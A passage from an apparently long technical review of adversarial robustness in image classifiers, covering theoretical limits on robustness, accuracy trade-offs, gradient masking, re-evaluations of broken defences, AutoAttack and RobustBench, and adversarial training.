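Points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, and expanding a set that large by a short distance makes it cover almost the whole cube. This leaves only a small region where pictures are both correctly classified and further than ε from the boundary. Unless the class's pictures are densely concentrated in that region, nearly all of them are vulnerable.

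If the class is evenly spread, at least 99.97% of its pictures would be misclassified or vulnerable at ε = 1, equivalent to moving each value in a CIFAR-10-sized picture by less than 5/255. But an evenly spread class would look like television static, and the guarantee is very sensitive to this assumption. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, equivalent to moving every value by 8/255, the guarantee disappears once the density U reaches about 2 billion. A class would reach that density if its pixel values ran evenly from 0 to 0.993 instead of from 0 to 1, because the small increase in density multiplies over 3,072 dimensions. For ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even for an evenly spread class. A class without the guarantee may still be vulnerable, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

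Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of pixels is not enough to explain vulnerability. They enlarged MNIST's 28 × 28 pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. Doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 budget needed to defeat every possible classifier, but it also doubles the ℓ2 size of the picture, so the digits are no easier to attack relative to their size. The enlarged digits have about as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures (3,136 and 3,072), yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10 pictures being more complex and so filling more of the cube.

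*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies isoperimetric inequalities to the networks themselves. It covers networks with random weights, so it leaves open how much training could change the result.

### Natural images fill a tiny part of the space

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that their limit applied to real images. On MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits, yet the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow about five times the robustness without any improvement in accuracy.

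Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what the data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that the possible inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that some classifier is right on all but a share δ of the data under every ℓ2 change up to ε. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its pictures in a region with this volume:

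volume ≤ e^(−nε) × volume of everything the classifier assigns to that class

The proof starts from the fact that a picture survives the attack only if it lies deeper than ε inside its class's region. In high dimensions, removing a layer of thickness ε from a region removes almost all of its volume, so the surviving pictures must lie in the tiny part that remains. For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's and an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the factor e^(−nε) is about 10⁻⁸⁴ after rescaling to a ball that just contains the cube of possible pictures. Fitting into such a small fraction is less demanding than it looks, because a cube in 3,072 dimensions loses the same proportion of its volume when each side is shortened by 6%.

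Even if each class is concentrated in a small volume, a robust classifier may not exist, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, that a robust classifier exists if each class concentrates in its own region and few pictures of any class come within 2ε of another class's region. One of their examples is on the sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved a similar limit. The first class clusters around a fixed point, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the second fills the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 separates them. An attack of size 0.01 can reach this cut from only the outer tenth of the cluster, and in high dimensions from almost none of the second class. The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues doesn't rule this out because the density of the first class has no upper bound.

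Pal and colleagues argue that natural images must be concentrated because people classify them robustly. The argument is persuasive, but human robustness is not fully independent evidence, because people also decide what the correct labels are. It also can't be tested with the gradient attacks that networks face, because nobody can compute a gradient through a person. Salvatore and colleagues measured how natural pictures of a class vary and found only a few directions, which is further evidence of concentration. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the concentration theorems as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. The theorems of Pal and colleagues establish that a robust classifier exists, but in general give no way to find it.

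### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

A robust classifier might exist and still be less accurate than a fragile one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an invented task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input contains:

- one strong feature, which equals the correct label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η can be 3/√d.

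The weak features are non-robust, like the faint texture in the previous section. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of their average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every number by 2η, or 0.06, shifts each mean from +0.03 to −0.03 or the reverse. The weak features then look exactly as they would for the other label, while the strong feature barely changes. Against this attacker:

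robust accuracy ≤ 0.95 ÷ 0.05 × clean error rate = 19 × clean error rate

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean inputs. Because the classifier errs on only 1% of all clean inputs, it can misclassify at most a fifth of that 5%, so it must follow the weak features against the strong one at least 80% of the time. After the attack, 95% of inputs have a correct strong feature and reversed weak ones, so they look just like that clean 5%. The classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, but they are now wrong, so it gets at most 20% of these inputs right, or 19% of all inputs. In the other 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label, so these inputs don't raise the limit.

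The limit follows from the task itself, so no amount of data removes it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so giving up only four points of clean accuracy raises the limit on accuracy under attack from 19% to 95%.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real image datasets are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones.

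| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels. Half the distance between classes matters because of a simple theorem. Suppose pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from the cats and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. This classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust at every budget below r. Its scores also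 change slowly between classes, and Yang and colleagues argue that neural networks should be able to do the same.

The invented task has no such separation, since its normal distributions extend without limit and overlap. Its theorem also requires a budget large enough to shift each weak feature's mean to that of the other class. Other researchers have calculated the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on standard datasets and, according to Yang and colleagues, found it to be zero at typical budgets. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the method, which treats the attack as a transport problem and calculates how much of one class the attacker could move onto another.

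This is strong evidence that overlap between classes doesn't force a trade-off on these benchmarks. But the theorem's classifier is constructed using every possible picture of each class, while a real one is trained on only a sample. A new picture of a dog may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to a training picture of a cat than to any training picture of a dog. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect classifier might exist, but pointed out that networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features and lose it when robust training makes those features unusable. Adversarial training does lower clean accuracy in practice, and the separation between classes in these datasets shows only that this loss isn't inevitable.

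Part of the conflict may come from how researchers define robust error. The usual definition compares the model's label probabilities for an altered picture with the true probabilities for the original. If the true probabilities differ slightly between the two pictures, even a model that gave the true probabilities for every picture would have some error. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes comparing the model's probabilities with the true probabilities for the altered picture instead.

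### What it takes to learn a robust classifier

When Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially, its robust accuracy was about 93% on the training pictures but only 44% on the test pictures. One explanation for this gap is a shortage of training data.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes centred on opposite points, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and each example adds normal noise with a standard deviation σ of up to about d^(1/4). In 3,072 dimensions, d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so the noise in a single coordinate can far exceed the signal. Even so, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks needs many more:

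examples needed ≈ ε² × √d (up to constants and a factor of log d)

A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. Suppose a linear classifier's weights are the average of n examples, each multiplied by its label. The signals in all d coordinates add up to a score of about d. The noise in each weight is about σ/√n, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit all of it, lowering the score by about ε × d × σ/√n. The classifier is robust only if this drop is smaller than d, so n must exceed ε²σ², or ε²√d at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better.

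They also found an exception when every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values completely undoes any small change, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost entirely black or white, which may help explain why robustness was much easier to achieve on them than on CIFAR-10.

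The extra examples don't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, in the same model, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones can produce an accurate and robust classifier. The unlabelled examples reveal the line through the two centres, and the label is needed only to tell which centre belongs to which class.

More data may still not be enough for every task. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a "no free robustness" theorem. For any dataset size, there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

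- each problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy;
- one learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy;
- every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing.

Showing that a robust classifier exists, as Yang and colleagues did, therefore doesn't show that one can be learned from the available data, even when an accurate classifier is easy to learn. However, the theorem's family of problems changes with the dataset size, and the theorem doesn't show that photographs belong to such a family.

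Size is another possible cost. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit all their training labels, including noise in those labels. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A low value keeps the scores from changing much under a small attack. For n training examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they proved:

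Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(n × d ÷ p)

A model needs about n parameters to fit n labels, but about n × d to fit them smoothly, where d is the dimension of the data. The proof assumes that the data satisfy an isoperimetric property like that of a high-dimensional sphere. Under this assumption, any single smooth function is almost constant over most of the data, so it is very unlikely to match noisy labels at n random points. A model with more parameters can represent more functions, and it needs about n × d parameters before one of its smooth functions is likely to fit.

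Ignoring constants, the law requires about 154 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and about 193 billion for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. These figures depend on the isoperimetric assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker limit of about √(n ÷ p) for arbitrary data, under which a number of parameters proportional to n, without the factor d, may be enough. For CIFAR-10, this would be on the order of 50,000 parameters. If natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, the true requirement could be well below the original figure. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that more recent work has extended the law from squared error to the losses common in classification. In every version, a smooth fit requires a large network, but a large network can still be fragile.

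Finally, a robust classifier may exist, and the data may be sufficient, but finding it may take too long. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task with a robust classifier that would take exponentially many queries to learn for any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The proof doesn't cover nearest-neighbour methods, which don't learn this way. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) strengthens the result with a task whose best classifier tolerates changes almost as large as the inputs. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn it. Both tasks were designed to be hard, however, and there is no evidence that ordinary tasks, such as recognising a cat, are hard for the same reasons.

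### Why random testing misses the weakness

Gilmer and colleagues' network passed 20 million random tests but still had errors near typical points. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues explain in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) how a classifier can withstand large random changes to its input but fail when tiny changes are chosen to fool it.

Their simplest model has two classes spread over two balls of radius 1. Suppose the centres are only 0.1 apart, and the classifier cuts the space halfway between them. In two dimensions the balls would overlap almost completely, and the classifier would do little better than guessing. In 10,000 dimensions, nearly every point of a ball lies very close to the flat slice through its centre, so the two classes barely mix. For evenly spread data, their theorems give these limits:

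- the classifier is right on more than 99.999% of points;
- more than 99.999% of points have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1;
- a random change of length up to 0.5 causes an error at most about 0.4% of the time.

Nearly every point is about 0.05 from the boundary, so a short push in the right direction is enough to cross it. Random changes are much weaker for the same reason as in a linear model, which is that little of their length points towards the boundary (here, typically only about a hundredth). In this two-ball model, a change that pushes one point well past the boundary will probably do the same to other points of its class.

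The guarantees weaken quickly when the data are uneven, as real images are, so Sutton and colleagues also trained a network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and used a gradient attack to look for a small adversarial change to each picture. When they found one, they also tried 2,000 random changes at each of several lengths, up to ten times the ℓ2 length of the adversarial change. Most pictures were vulnerable to the attack, but even the longest random changes rarely caused an error.

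If the boundary near a CIFAR-10 picture were flat, a random change ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one would cross it and cause an error only about once in 67 million tries. A tester who tried 2,000 such changes would almost certainly find no errors and might conclude that the picture was safe. In Sutton and colleagues' experiments, adding even large amounts of random noise during training did little to reduce vulnerability and caused a large drop in accuracy.

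## How is a claim of robustness tested, and why have so many failed?

An attack finds errors that random changes miss, but it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, as the PGD results in the first section showed. A researcher who tests a weak defence with a weak attack will therefore overestimate the defence's robustness.

Combining several attacks can give a tighter upper limit on a model's robust accuracy than the best single attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend using the most successful attack for each picture. If one attack fools the model on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half, the model's accuracy is 50% against each attack, but its robust accuracy is 0%.

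Certificates give a lower bound on a model's robustness, but that bound is often very low. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks models by attacks alone because attacks give an upper bound that is usually much closer to the true value. How close that upper bound is depends on the attack, and *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) points out that black-box attacks generally come with no guarantee of success.

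### How a defence can hide its weakness

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Take the picture from the first section on which "cat" scores 3.1 and "dog" scores 2.4, and ignore the other labels. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. With two labels, its gradient is:

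gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the margin

The margin is 0.7, which makes p about 0.67 and the factor 1 − p about 0.33. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change which score is highest for any possible picture, so every decision and boundary distance stays the same. But the margin is now 700 and 1 − p is about 10⁻³⁰⁴, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so it never leaves its starting point.

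Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost all the gradient values were exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant. They also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified picture it is:

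DLR loss = −(highest score − second highest) ÷ (highest score − third highest)

If "frog" comes third with a score of 1.1, the loss is −0.7 ÷ 2.0, or −0.35. Multiplying every score by 1,000 does not change the loss.

Randomness can also hide the direction an attacker needs. If a defence randomly alters each picture before classifying it, the gradient partly depends on the random draw and may point elsewhere on the next one. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye and colleagues tested a network that randomly switched off some of its units and that its designers had tested only against a single-step attack. They averaged the gradient over 10 draws at each step and corrected a numerical fault in the gradients, which reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031.

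They list five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working well. An attacker with an unlimited budget, for example, could replace the cat with a dog. The list may not cover every case, but it is easy to check, and one of these signs sometimes appears in the paper that proposes the defence. One such defence was 80% accurate under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% accurate on examples transferred from another model.

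### Twenty-two defences tested again

That defence was thermometer encoding, one of nine methods that Athalye and colleagues re-examined. They covered every paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, including one whose method detected adversarial examples instead of resisting them. Seven of the nine methods relied on masking that followed from their design. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

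Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged but occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Attacks using this approximate gradient reduced accuracy from 50% to 0%.

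By 2020, nearly all new defences were tested against an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, up from almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether this had made claims of robustness reliable. They chose 13 defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported all 13 results. They circumvented every defence, and left most no more accurate under attack than an undefended model. Twelve of the 13 teams that designed the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

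The table gives some examples from both re-evaluations, at ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | Data | Claimed robust accuracy | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

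k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to make the gradient useless, since even a tiny change to the picture alters which activations survive. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD with 400 steps instead of 40, the loss jumped up and down and the attack succeeded only by luck. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the picture, which smoothed out the jumps, and the defence failed on nearly every picture.

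Both masking defences made adversarial training less effective. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for adversarial training alone, compared with 30% after adding thermometer encoding. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the attack used in training, and the masking had weakened that attack.

Other evaluations failed because the attack optimised for the wrong goal. *The Odds are Odd* proposed adding noise to each input and rejecting the input if its scores shifted in an unusual way, and reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples. But ordinary PGD pushes the wrong label's score far higher than it would be on a natural picture, which helped the defence detect the attack. Tramèr and colleagues searched for a change that made all the scores match those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detection rate fell to 17%, and to 0% when they also averaged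 over the noise.

Of the 22 peer-reviewed methods in the two reviews, only two were as robust as claimed, and both were forms of adversarial training. The defences weren't sampled at random, so this result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also reports ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner had broken earlier. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks, which suggests that the original evaluators could have found the weaknesses themselves.

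### A standard set of attacks

Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning it to each defence. Standard PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a model look robust. Their Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it usually halves the step size and continues from the best point found so far.

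AutoAttack combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two existing methods:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, again for nine labels.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that sends the model up to 5,000 altered versions of a picture and uses no gradients.

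AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly as a safeguard against gradient masking, because Square Attack doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower in 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

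RobustBench turned this test into a public leaderboard, which *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. It fixes the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for both CIFAR datasets. The four attacks run in sequence, each on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The organisers run the test independently of whoever submitted the model.

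They accept only models that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are not zero in general.
- They give the same output every time for the same input.
- They don't solve an optimisation problem each time they classify a picture.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores to an open competition with inflated ones. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues studied one defence that misclassified the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed just by submitting it repeatedly.

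Even within the rules, designers might produce defences that resist only these four attacks. RobustBench therefore flags results that look unreliable, invites outside attacks, and lists AutoAttack's accuracy estimate alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in an early edition, the outside attacks lowered the score by no more than 0.06 percentage points. This suggests that AutoAttack's estimates are tight for this kind of model, but it is little evidence about defences that the rules exclude.

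### A claim from 2024 and its re-evaluation

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained models without adversarial training. The network receives four copies of each picture, at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes, and small classifiers attached to its inner layers each score the labels. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, most of the inner layers still label it a dog.

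A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts the highest remaining value for each label, and then takes the third-highest value for each label. This prevents one badly fooled classifier from deciding the result. It also means the classifier that determines a label's score keeps changing during the attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, using the version of AutoAttack for randomised models with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, ahead of the leaderboard's best. The CIFAR-10 figures came from only 128 images, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points, almost as large as the claimed lead. Other results were also encouraging. When an attack started from a blank image and aimed for a label,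 it produced a recognisable image, and their checks suggested that the method was very likely not masking gradients.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe masking. They plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. They also tested the attack itself by retraining the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checking whether the attack found it. The original attack passed this test only 60% of the time.

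For their own attack, they made a copy of the model and replaced CrossMax with a plain average, which made the gradient more useful. They searched for adversarial examples on this copy, then tried them on the real defence. The table shows robust accuracy as they added each technique.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
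| Adding transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more averaging, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a similar one based on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures are averages over ten runs on 100 test pictures, so differences of a few points mean little, but the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues trained the models with the code that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had released. They couldn't test the larger combinations behind the 72% and 78% claims because those combinations weren't public, so the direct comparison is between 61.8% and 10.9%.

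The first version of this re-evaluation was itself wrong. It ran several attack stages in a row and applied each stage's limit to the previous stage's result instead of the original picture, so the total change could keep growing. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reported that some changes reached 160/255, twenty times the limit, and that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when the attack stayed within the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and thanked him. The corrected results partly support both sides, since 11% to 14% is more than an undefended network usually keeps at this budget, but far less than the original claim. To prevent such mistakes, Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program, a useful safeguard because anyone can measure how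 far a saved picture is from the original.

The recognisable images were poor evidence of robustness. Many robust models have gradients that people can interpret, but Zhang and colleagues showed again that a model with such gradients can still have little robustness.

Steady gradients can also be a misleading sign of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, one at a budget of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. During an attack at 0.1, the network trained at 0.1 had a much steadier gradient, with an average cosine similarity of 0.76 at the first step, compared with 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2. But under a stronger attack at 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 had a robust accuracy of only 8%, compared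 with 68% for the other.

Durgule also reports that the two networks' loss curves were nearly the same, and concludes that such curves don't reliably distinguish strong models from weak ones. This conclusion is less convincing because the curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the networks had similar robust accuracies (73% and 75%), so you would expect similar curves. Durgule found it more informative to count the steps before each picture's label changed, although this count also depends on the attack's step size.

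### Cleaning the picture first

Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier. An early one, PixelDefend, used a generative model, which learns how probable different pictures are, to replace each input with a more probable picture close to it. The paper claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of size 0.031. It dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical because the gradient through the long cleaning process took a lot of computation and tended to vanish.

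Athalye and colleagues avoided that calculation. Purification is supposed to change a picture only slightly, so they ran the purifier as usual but computed the gradient as if it had changed nothing. Accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training gave no extra robustness.

Athalye and colleagues also tested Defense-GAN, another purifier, which replaces each input with a similar image that its generator can produce. They found a more basic problem with this defense. On handwritten digits, some of the images the generator can produce are themselves adversarial examples, which even a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. The real purifier was imperfect and altered some of them, so the practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

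Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which are trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The defence adds noise to the input to mask the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps. The result is random and the calculation is long, so the defence combines the two difficulties that misled earlier evaluators. RobustBench's rules exclude random models, and a high score against a standard attack is weak evidence that such a model is robust. A convincing test has to attack the purifier and classifier together, average over the noise, and check whether the approximate gradients still lead to errors.

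### How much of the testing can a program do?

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's fixed combination of attacks with one that a program assembles. The program chooses from the attacks already in AutoAttack, so it can find a better combination, but it can't detect that a component such as CrossMax is hiding the gradient and build a copy of the model without it.

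Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because none of their strategies would have worked on all 13 defences. This seems less certain if, as Zhang and colleagues argue, breaking a defence no longer takes new research ideas, only the thorough use of known techniques until the defence breaks or the options run out. A program could do much of that if it could read a defence's code and work out which part to attack. But if it failed to break the defence, the accuracy it measured would still be only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

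## How much robustness does adversarial training buy, and at what cost?

The only two defences that held up in the reviews by Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues were forms of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. With this method, robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has risen from at most 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network to about 74% for the best networks now. An ordinarily trained network keeps almost no accuracy under the same attack, but makes fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures.

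### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and δ is the attacker's change to picture x, whose correct label is y. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. A training step goes as follows, with the attack settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for CIFAR-10:

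1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Attack each picture with 10 PGD steps of 2/255, using the network's current weights and staying within 8/255 of the original.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked pictures, keeping their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, then discard the attacked pictures.

Adversarial training needs new attacks for each batch because the weights change after every step. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that generating these attacks makes each step take nine times as much compute as a step of ordinary training.

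The linear cat-or-dog model shows what these steps do to the weights. Suppose one pixel value is on average 0.01 brighter than usual in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures, and the model gives it a positive weight. Ordinary training tends to increase this weight because the value helps to identify cats. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, can reverse the difference. The value then points to the wrong class, so adversarial training reduces its weight. If the original difference were 0.1, the value would still be 0.069 brighter than usual in cats after the attack, and the model would still use it. Adversarial training therefore makes the model rely less on many faint signals and more on a few strong ones.

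However, PGD may not find the most damaging change. Brau and colleagues point out that training therefore minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee about the trained network. The network's robustness still has to be measured with attacks.

### Separating accuracy from stability

A picture can fail under attack in two ways. The network may misclassify it even without an attack, or may classify it correctly but have a decision boundary within reach:

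robust error = clean error + share of pictures classified correctly but within ε of the boundary

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network misclassified 632 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures without an attack and another 1,997 only under attack.

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a training method called TRADES on this split, in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss has one term for each part:

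TRADES loss = L(f(x), y) + β × maximum over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of label probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The first term is low when the network gives the unaltered picture its correct label. The second is low when the attack barely changes the network's probabilities, whether or not they favour the correct label. The number β sets the weight of the second term.

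Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 80% on a clean cat picture and 60% after the attack, with "dog" getting the rest. The first term is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, and the divergence is 0.09. With β = 5, the total is 0.68, and about two thirds of it comes from the divergence. The network can reduce that part by moving the decision boundary away from the picture, or by making less confident predictions on all pictures, which can lower accuracy.

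*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* measured the effect of β, the weight on stability, on a vision transformer. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and fell to 70.7% at β = 6, so raising β past 3 made both worse. The best value depends on the network. Earlier researchers had found β = 5 best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that have dominated this research on CIFAR-10.

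### Why longer training can reduce robustness

Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was far more robust on its training pictures than on test pictures. *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) shows how this gap develops. Robust accuracy on test pictures typically peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments. It then falls while robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. Stopping training near the peak matched almost all the improvements that researchers had claimed for newer versions of adversarial training.

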